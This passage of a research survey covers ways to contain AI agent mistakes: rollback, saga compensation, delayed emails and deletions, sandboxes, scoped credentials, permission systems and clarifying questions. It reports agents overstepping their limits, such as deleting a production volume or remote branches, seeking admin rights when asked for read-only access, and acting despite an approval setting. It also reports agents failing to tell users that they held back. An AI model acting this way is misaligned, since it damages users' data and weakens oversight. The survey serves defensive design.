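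A second test measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, deleting or searching files. With YoloFS, Claude Code had to wait for the user an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9 without it, and its success rate was about the same (99% versus 98%). OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox first, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where Claude Code interrupted the user 0.8 times per task on its own and never with YoloFS. These counts exclude the final review, so a user who reads the staged changes carefully saves less time than the figures suggest.

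YoloFS covers only files, so it could not have staged the deletion at PocketOS, which was a request to another company's server. At most, it could have prompted Crane for approval before the agent read the file containing the token, if a rule covered that file.

Returning to a snapshot can also confuse the agent, which may remember changes that no longer exist. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by restoring the agent's conversation and its environment to the same point, while keeping separate notes. These record the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed, but nothing about the current state, which the rollback may have changed. Across three sets of long tasks, this raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points. Anything the rollback cannot reverse, such as a sent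 email, also belongs in the notes.

### Cancelling completed steps in reverse order

For bookings, payments and other actions outside the user's computer, most designs use the saga, a pattern that the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for all the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel but cannot get a train would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

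The pattern assumes that the failed step did nothing. But a payment service can take the money and then lose the connection before confirming, so the agent gets an error even though the customer has paid. *Atomix* included faults of this kind in its tests, and its recovery method helped most with these.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga to language models. Compensation needs exact details, such as a confirmation number, which a model can lose track of in a long session, so SagaLLM stores them outside the model. It records the task's data, the dependencies between operations, and each operation's inputs, results, reasons and compensating step. Separate agents with short, narrow instructions check the work.

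The tests provide little evidence about compensation. In March 2025, Chang and Geng tried four planning problems, including a family dinner whose host must not leave the oven unattended. When a delayed flight forced a change of plan, Claude 3.7 sent the host out while the turkey was cooking. Chang and Geng explain how SagaLLM's records and checks would prevent this, but they give no success rates. The problems also required rearranging a timetable rather than cancelling a booking.

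Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, provide better evidence that undo helps an agent. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Before each attempt it records the state of the system, then it runs up to 20 commands and calculates how serious the remaining problem is:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × failed machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. If μ is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise it reverses them, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, an attempt to install a faulty version raises μ from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

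Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed attempt and try again. It solved three when it could try again without undoing the previous attempt, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs tended to leave the system in a worse state for the next attempt. The full version took longer, averaging 812 seconds per problem compared with 73 for the single attempt. STRATUS also solved nine of a second set of 18 problems, but it solved eight of them by restarting a component. This removed the artificial fault, but might not fix a real one.

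This kind of undo depends on a reliable measure of damage, which few office tasks have. If a command deleted last year's invoices without triggering an alert, μ would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the recovery to ordinary code instead of the agent's model. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it undoes all the completed steps in reverse order and reports these actions to the agent.

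To cancel a flight, RAC needs information about which tool reverses a booking and where to find the confirmation number. A developer can supply this when setting up the agent, or the tool's maker can add it to the tool's MCP description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a model to work it out.

On simulated customer service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline cases, 100% of retail cases and 99% of telecom cases. The same type of agent without RAC succeeded in 82%, 90% and 45%, respectively, and SagaLLM succeeded in 97%, 98% and 100%. These figures count a case as a success if the agent handed it to a person and left nothing half done. The team then added three harder problems with failures the instructions had not mentioned, and ran each three times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

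| Problem | Agent alone | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two must be cancelled | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the methods. The comparison with SagaLLM is also weak because its published code did not work. Perera and colleagues messaged its authors, got no reply, and tested a version they had repaired themselves. The flight bookings are the clearest test of compensation, and RAC failed one of its three runs on them. When Perera and colleagues repeated the flight-booking problem with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four methods failed every time.

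There is even less evidence from real use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found only one study of agent applications in production.

SagaLLM and RAC start cancelling steps when one fails or a check rejects it, but faulty delegation often produces no error. The command that deleted the old branches, for example, ran successfully. RAC lets developers describe other errors for a model to look for, but they have to anticipate those errors. Its log may therefore be more useful than its automatic rollback, because a user who notices a mistake an hour later could use the log to find how to cancel each step. RAC does not yet let users choose which steps to cancel and always rolls back everything.

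### When a tool has no known undo

If RAC cannot find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this by arguing that some actions, such as printing a page, cannot be undone, and that an agent could not do much ordinary work if it stopped with an error each time. They leave better solutions, such as letting the user decide, for later research.

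They are right that stopping has drawbacks, but the rule confuses whether the agent may print the page with what the log should contain if the task later fails. RAC could allow the printing and still record that nobody can reverse it. Suppose an agent books two flights, emails the passengers to confirm them, and then fails to book a third. RAC would currently cancel the two flights and ignore the email. The agent could then read the rollback report and conclude that nothing was left to do, while two people still believed they had a flight.

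Judging by Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, a rule that treated both no-effect and irreversible tools as harmless would be wrong about roughly a quarter of them, including the ones that matter most.

STRATUS refuses any action it has no way to undo, or replaces it with one it can undo. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive actions and that perfect undo is still not achievable in complex systems. Refusal suits a repair agent that can try something else, but it would stop an office assistant from sending any email. A more workable default would be to run tools known to change nothing, ask the user about unknown ones, and list every action that the rollback could not reverse.

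### Delaying emails, payments and deletions

Some irreversible actions can be delayed. Atomix holds emails and money transfers until the other steps in the same part of the task have succeeded. The agent receives a message that the email is queued and continues working. If a step fails, Atomix discards the email. In a test, Atomix sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have.

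Atomix also did well when the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail on simulated retail tasks. It completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly, while saga-style compensation, like some other methods, completed at most 7%. A simpler method, which returns to a checkpoint and replays the work, completed 16 tasks, but it cannot hold back an email. Atomix depends on someone having classified each action correctly. It also does not check whether the user wanted an email sent, so it will send one addressed to the wrong customer if every step succeeds.

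*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the delay to the whole task. The system makes file changes in a separate copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks everything together before releasing any of it. This can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as when an agent reads a log file containing a password, summarises it, and drafts a message to colleagues that includes the password. In all 45 test tasks that led to a forbidden action, Cordon stopped the action before it took effect, compared with 14 for the team's versions of existing defences. Cordon cannot roll back a message after releasing it.

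An outbox does not work when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. For example, an agent cannot plan a train journey around a flight until it knows the airline has accepted the booking. Atomix therefore makes reservations immediately and cancels them if necessary.

Deletions can usually wait much longer, since few tasks depend on the data being gone. The 48 hours that Railway now allows would have been enough for Crane, who discovered the loss quickly. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed only later, and another 8% had not noticed at all. In that 8%, the harm was typically a silent leak of passwords or keys. A lecturer who opens a set of notes once a year needs far more than 48 hours to notice that they are gone. Keeping deleted files longer takes up storage, though, and preserves confidential data after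 the user has asked for its removal.

No waiting period helps once a secret has leaked, although the owner can limit further harm by replacing a leaked password.

### What the law offers a buyer

If an agent buys the wrong thing and the seller refuses to cancel, the buyer may still have a legal right to reverse the purchase. In the European Union, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. They need not give a reason, so the right should also apply when a consumer's agent placed the order. The consumer may have to pay for returning the goods. The right does not cover hotel rooms, car hire or event tickets for fixed dates, which people are likely to ask an agent to buy. It also excludes goods made to order, most passenger transport and purchases by businesses.

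The United States has no general federal right to return an online purchase. The closest equivalent for mistakes is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted. The act's term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each action, including an ordinary online checkout. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if that agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have gained no benefit from them. A shopper who typed 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page could cancel the order under this rule.

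A buyer whose own AI agent ordered 100 probably could not undo the order. The rule covers errors that the individual makes, and here the buyer's program made the error. The official comment on the act leaves errors by electronic agents to other rules, mainly the general law of mistake, which is harder to rely on. The buyer could argue that the real error was an unclear instruction, but that instruction went to their own agent, not to the seller's. Most online shops also show a page for checking the order, which gives the buyer a chance to correct the error even if only the agent saw the page.

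Section 14 of the act adds that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. An American buyer should therefore expect the purchase to be binding, and would have to rely on the seller's returns policy to reverse it. Chang and Geng list the cancellation policy and its deadline among the details to store for each booking. A shopping agent needs the same record for every order.

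## Limiting what the agent can reach

Undo cannot make a leaked password secret again, and it often cannot reverse a purchase. An agent that never had the password or the bank card cannot cause either problem. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes least privilege among eight principles for designing secure computers. Under this principle, every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error.

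Two of their other principles matter for agents. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults mean that it refuses access unless a rule permits it. A forgotten permission then blocks legitimate work, which the user soon notices. If the system allowed access by default, a forgotten prohibition might go unnoticed until the damage was done.

### Why agents strain the principle

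Least privilege assumes somebody knows in advance what the job requires. A payroll program does roughly the same thing every month, so its developer can list the files it reads. An agent told to find out why a website is slow might need a log, a settings file or a database, and it learns which one only as it works.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials from the start. Even an agent with the right tools can have too much access. An agent answering a customer's complaint needs to send email, but only to that customer. It may need the customer's last order but not their full history, and any agent it passes part of the work to may need even less access.

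Limits on an agent's access have to come from outside its model, because agents do not reliably choose the option with less access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that they frequently pick a tool with more privileges than the task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A second model blocked the attempt.

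### Rules on tools, commands and files

Zhong and colleagues compared how six coding harnesses set up their three usual guardrails.

| Harness | Built-in tools, inside the project | Built-in tools, outside the project | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 | On, but can rerun a failed command outside it |
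| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, but can rerun a failed command outside it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 | Optional |

Anthropic has since changed the default on its individual and team plans so that a second model, rather than the user, reviews Claude Code's actions.

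A harness can enforce rules on its built-in tools exactly, because it carries out those calls itself and can identify which file each one affects. Shell commands bypass these rules. Filtering commands by their wording is unreliable, because even a filter as long as Copilot's, at 5,600 lines of code, cannot cover every other way to get the same result. A list of forbidden commands also reverses the fail-safe default of denying anything not explicitly permitted, since the harness allows any command its developers forgot to list.

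Setting permissions on the files themselves protects against much more, as the accident with the 614 folders illustrates. The agent's command named the test copy, so a filter looking for the location of the originals would not have blocked it. But the agent only needed to read the originals, and if it had had read-only access to them, the operating system would have refused to delete them. The operating system checks permission on the file it is about to delete, regardless of how the command reached it. The same restriction would also have stopped a Python script or a cleanup program that nobody had thought to put on a list.

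File permissions reliably limit an agent only if it runs in a sandbox or under its own user account, because a program with the user's full privileges can usually change the permissions back. They also allow or block edits to a file regardless of whether the edits are good.

### What sandboxes prevent

A sandbox applies such rules to every program that a command starts. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in October 2025. It lets shell commands read and write in the project folder but blocks changes outside it. Internet traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows approved sites and prompts the user about new ones.

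According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure comes from the company that sells the agent, and it measures interruptions rather than accidents. Prompts fell because the agent no longer has to ask before working inside the sandbox, where it can still ruin the project.

Anthropic's documentation warns that this sandbox restricts only shell commands. The built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points) still run directly on the user's machine. Putting the whole harness in a container or virtual machine restricts these too, but any internet access still gives the agent a way to leak what it can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes led Anthropic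 to revise its designs.

Sandboxes can be inconvenient to adjust. Two common tools for building them, Docker and Bubblewrap, set at launch which files the agent can see. If the agent later needs another folder, the user has to rebuild the sandbox and rerun the failed work.

### Separate credentials and read-only access

A sandbox on the user's computer has little control over what happens on another company's servers, where the agent can do whatever its credentials permit. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, observes that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials for every task its role might involve. He argues for issuing only the credentials each task needs, since an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have. PocketOS, for example, lost its volume through a token created for other work.

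Access can also be appropriate when granted but too broad later. *CreepScope* (2026) separates whether each call was authorised from whether the agent kept access it had finished using. Checks on individual calls don't detect this leftover access, but a credential that expires when the task ends removes it.

The version of Claude Code that runs in Anthropic's cloud keeps the user's real git credentials outside the sandbox. The agent has a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each git request, including whether it changes only the branch set for the task, and then adds the real credential. If the agent in the "clean up old branches" case had used this setup, the proxy should have blocked it from deleting the other remote branches, however the agent had interpreted the request.

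Many online services offer limited access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user connect an app without giving it their password. The app receives a token with one or more scopes, each permitting a particular set of operations. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent that writes reports can read data and run analyses, but cannot change or export the data. For databases, *BridgeScope* (Weng, Liu and colleagues) divides an agent's access into separate operations, which makes it easier to let the agent read data without letting it delete any. The database should enforce these limits through the agent's account, not by checking the wording of each query.

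Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting or altering anything, but an agent that also has an email tool can still disclose what it has read. Most delegated tasks require the agent to change something, so users can instead set a different rule for each action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of letting Claude read a calendar freely but requiring approval before it sends an invitation.

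### Spending caps and signed mandates

An agent that can spend money needs limits on the amount as well as on the tools it can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent can use but do not, by default, authorise each call. Unless the developer adds a check, an agent that can pay $20 can also pay $20,000. A cap should cover the total as well as each payment, or the agent could make the same small purchase a hundred times. Setting the cap with the bank or on a separate card is safer because it still applies if the harness fails.

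A spending cap limits the loss from a payment but does not ensure that the payment is correct. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel $30 instead. Almost any cap would allow that payment. The paper makes the same criticism of sandboxes and restricted tools, which do not establish whether a permitted action is what the user meant.

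Signed payment mandates record more of what the user wants. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user who is present signs the exact basket and price with a cryptographic key. A user who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. The seller and the payment company can check the purchase against what the user signed. That check would catch an agent that bought ten items instead of one, if the mandate specified the number. A mandate for "two concert tickets under $200" would still allow tickets for the wrong evening, and the signature could make that purchase harder to dispute.

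### Turning a task into permissions

All these limits require someone to decide what to permit. A person can write the rules beforehand, which makes them predictable and easy to inspect, but they will be too narrow for some tasks and too broad for others. Fixed rules like these contributed to many of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, so YoloFS prompts the user about files as the agent reaches them. Other systems derive the rules from the task.

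In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the rules and ordinary code enforces them. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes allowing the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent learns the account name, the model proposes restricting posts to that account.

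Progent treats these two changes differently. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set under the proposed rules, the change is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to Progent's rules counts as a narrowing if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. Progent checks this with a solver, a program that tests logical formulas. It applies narrowings automatically, but a change that allows any new call requires approval. The developer can send that decision to a person or set Progent to approve or refuse all such changes.

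In tests of Progent on simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, only 6% of rule changes required approval. The researchers had already allowed the harmless read-only tools, which probably lowered the figure. Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced task success slightly or not at all, depending on the agent's model. Agents completed fewer tasks when the initial rules were frozen than when the rules could widen automatically. A simpler defence, in which a model chose the allowed tools at the start without considering their arguments, reduced task success more than Progent did. These comparisons favour detailed, adjustable rules over fixed lists of tools.

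However, the tests mainly measured protection against attackers, and their instructions were not designed to mislead an honest agent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can lead Progent to allow too much. If the model writing the rules read "clean up old branches" as including remote ones, it would write a rule allowing their deletion, and the enforcement code would apply it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to handwritten Progent rules, whose guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete.

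Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid using a model to choose permissions. The agent first submits a plan listing the operations it intends to carry out. MiniScope then finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers them by minimising

Σ cost(s) × x(s)

Here x(s) is 1 if the agent receives scope s and 0 if it does not, and cost(s) is the number of operations that the scope permits. Each planned operation needs at least one chosen scope that covers it. The calculation is useful because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, the scopes provide more than one way to authorise 24 of the 37 operations.

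If the agent lacks the necessary scopes, MiniScope asks the user to refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or always. It keeps the real credentials itself and checks each call before forwarding it.

Zhu and colleagues also used the method to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. Six had broader access than their functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading email, but its permissions also let it change and delete messages. It could perform 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

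MiniScope added 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Zhu and colleagues did not measure task success. They argue that MiniScope does not affect ordinary tasks because the agent's plan stays within the permissions granted, but this assumes the plan is complete and users approve what the task requires. A language model wrote the test requests, so they may be tidier than real ones.

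MiniScope finds the least access that an agent's plan requires, even if the plan is to delete the wrong emails. A request for permission to delete may surprise the user, but not if the task legitimately involves deleting other emails. Counting operations is also a crude measure of risk, since a scope that permits five kinds of reading is rated as riskier than one that permits a single kind of deletion, although the formula lets developers choose other ratings. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may be no single smallest permission. When two scopes are both sufficient and neither contains the other, somebody has to decide which is less dangerous.

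### What users can actually control

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let permissions differ between users, including Progent and MiniScope. Six let people write their rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from the request or other context. Twelve enforce the rules with a fixed procedure or by asking the user, rather than relying on a model's judgment. The survey compares designs but does not measure how many tasks each system causes to fail, so it cannot show which interferes least with useful work.

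Michael and Roesner assessed whether 21 systems demand little effort from users, state the rules in a mathematically precise form and enforce them predictably. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. The lack of this option is a serious omission, because people often discover that a permission was too broad only after seeing what the agent does with it.

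The two researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These generally let users change permissions, but the settings did not always work as their names suggested. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking for approval. When questioned, it said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is easy to delete, but the user could prevent this behaviour only by blocking the tool.

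Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without access, but reopening an old session restored it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, offered no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking for permission, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode did ask. These products change quickly, so anyone setting up an agent should test the current version with a harmless action instead of relying on the name of a setting.

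### How limits widen in use

Users also loosen the limits. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs code. Such a rule is almost as broad in practice, because a short Python program can delete files or start any other command. If both figures are shares of all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, only about 1.5% had written only narrower rules.

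The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Permission checks were turned off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had at some point either turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is weaker evidence of a habit, since it includes users who did this only once.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing approval prompts with a second model, so it had a reason to emphasise how users avoid the prompts. The figures also don't show how much danger resulted, because some of the sessions without checks may have run in a container or virtual machine, where a mistake can do less harm. But the figures do show that the permissions a company sets on the first day may be very different from those in force a few months later.

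The wording of commands probably contributes to this. A user who allows one exact Python command sees another prompt as soon as the agent changes a file name or an option, while allowing all Python commands ends the interruptions. A sandbox works better than a filter here, because the user can let any Python program run and still limit which files it can change. Anthropic's new default mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, but the rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

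## Getting the agent to ask when an instruction is unclear

An agent with permission to delete branches can still delete the wrong ones. If neither the instruction nor the files show which branches the user meant, the agent can only find out by asking.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways in which agents respond to an unclear request: they ask, they state an assumption and carry on, or they carry on without noticing that anything is missing. An agent told to "clean up old branches" might ask whether that includes remote branches, say it is assuming local branches only and delete those, or delete both kinds without mentioning the choice. Stating an assumption gives the user a chance to object, but only if the user reads it before the agent does something irreversible.

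### What a question is worth

A question takes up the user's time and holds up the work, so the answer has to improve the result by more than that. Decision theorists worked out how to price information in the 1960s, and the same calculation applies here:

value of asking = expected outcome with the answer − best expected outcome without it − cost of asking

Horvitz (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. "Mixed initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. His system, LookOut, read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It then weighed the benefits and drawbacks of doing nothing, asking, or opening the calendar and filling in an appointment.

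The branches case, with invented numbers, shows how the calculation works. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user meant only local branches and a 30% chance that they meant remote ones too. Doing what the user meant is worth 10. Deleting too few branches is worth 6, because the user still has some tidying to do. Wrongly deleting remote branches is worth −200.

| The agent's choice | User meant local only (70%) | User meant remote too (30%) | Expected outcome |
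|---|---|---|---|
| Delete local branches only | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Delete both kinds | −200 | 10 | −137 |
| Ask, then do what the user meant | 10 | 10 | 10, minus the cost of asking |

Without an answer, the agent does best by deleting only the local branches, which yields 8.8. Asking is therefore worth at most 1.2. If asking would leave the job waiting overnight for a reply, the agent should probably delete only the local branches without asking.

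Whether the agent should ask depends on how sure it is of what the user meant. Suppose asking counts as a loss of 1. If the chance that the user meant remote branches too is below 25%, the agent should delete only the local ones without asking. Between 25% and about 99.5%, it should ask, and only above that should it delete both kinds without asking. Even at 95% it should ask, because wrongly deleting the remote branches would do so much harm.

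Asking is worth little in the original example because the agent has a cautious option. If it could only delete both kinds or do nothing, doing nothing would be worth 0 and asking would be worth up to 10. A cautious, reversible default can therefore replace many questions. Horvitz recommended that software handle uncertainty by "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose.

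The default is even better if the agent reports what it left undone. If it deletes the local branches and says that the remote ones are still there, the user can ask it to delete those too. If that correction takes the user the same effort, *c*, as answering a question, asking first yields 10 − *c*, while acting first yields 10 − 0.3*c*, because the user needs to correct the agent only 30% of the time. This works only if the user reads the message and the default has done nothing irreversible, which rules out deleting the remote branches first and inviting corrections.

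The formula also relies on the agent's own estimates. An agent that has not thought of the second reading gives it no probability, so the question appears worthless. An agent that has considered both readings may still be overconfident. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to state its confidence in its actions on five sets of tasks. The model's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five.

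### How often agents notice that something is missing

Wen and colleagues tested three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one of the agents to find out what people leave out of their questions. In 176 cases, a researcher got an unsatisfactory answer and rewrote the question with more detail. Of the original questions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests.

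With all these details removed, the quality of the answers fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of these runs, and the other two agents in 2% or fewer. In 48% to 93% of runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. In one case, the full question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the reference to surgery, the agent wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score halved. The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a user checking the references would not have found out that the report answered a different question.

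Runs in which the agent stated an assumption often lost more quality than runs in which it noticed no gap in the question. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may mainly notice the larger gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Nobody had told the agents that a question might be incomplete, so the test shows what they do by default rather than what they can do.

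*AgentAbstain* covers agents that also change things. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built its 263 pairs of tasks in simulated offices, shops and similar settings. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task is almost identical, but one change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, means that the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

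None of the 17 models passed 60% of the pairs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back in 59.1% of those that did not. On pairs with an ambiguous action, the type closest to the branches case, the best score was 53.3%. Later models may do better, though progress has been uneven. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back correctly more often than their predecessors, while newer DeepSeek models and newer models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series got better at acting but worse at holding back.

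The most worrying result is that the agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something, even though a wrong change does more harm than a wrong report. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required information. Their behaviour did not reflect the formula's difference between losing 4 points and losing 210.

It also matters whether an agent raises a problem before or after it acts. Seven models were told to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, and they cancelled it before pointing out the contradiction. In another 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it did so without telling the user. That does no damage, but the user may think the job is done.

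More reasoning does not reliably make an agent ask for clarification. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few clarifying questions. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer under the interpretation it had already chosen.

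### Which missing facts matter

Agents that do ask questions often ask for the wrong things. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by having GPT-5 remove one to three kinds of information from real bug reports, then giving 700 shortened versions to a coding agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the shortened ones.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then used Shapley values, a way to divide the credit for a result among several factors, to estimate how much each kind of information mattered. Details of the error, such as the message a program printed when it crashed, received 34% of the credit. Guidance on how to fix the fault received 18%, software versions and settings 16%, and a description of what the program should have done 11%. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative. They add that people don't usually omit the most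 useful facts, but their figures conflict. They write that the expected behaviour is missing most often, in 65% of unclear reports, while their table gives that figure for details of the error.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. "Which Python version?" is easy to answer, but few people who report a fault could describe the order in which a program's internal components run. In the useful questions, the agent asked for something the user could see, copy or try, and for as little of it as possible.

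The team trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask such questions before the coding agent starts. They rewarded it for questions that were specific to the fault, not already answered in the report, answerable by the user, and about the more valuable kinds of information. They tested it on 250 shortened reports.

| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
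| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three faults, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. When the team left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. The user in these tests was another model, which took its answers from the full report. A real person might know less or more than the report contains.

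These figures measure task completion rather than accidents avoided. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with incomplete instructions, bears more directly on accidents. It estimates that clarification would raise success by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by 8.1 points when the surrounding context is unclear. Most of the estimated gain comes from finishing more of the task, and violations of the user's constraints would fall only a little. Clarifying questions may therefore help agents complete tasks more than they prevent overeager actions.

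### Teaching an agent when and what to ask

Simply telling a model to ask when in doubt works badly. Several research groups have therefore trained models to do so, or given them a procedure for deciding when to ask.

One approach rewards information gain, which is how much an answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. In Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a small separate model decides whether to put a question to the user on the agent's behalf. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal. They calculate how probable the model finds that goal before and after the exchange:

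reward = (log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)) / length of the goal

A question that makes the true goal more probable earns a positive reward, a distracting one can earn a negative reward, and staying silent earns zero. The simulated user gives details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the model could earn rewards by repeatedly asking for "more information".

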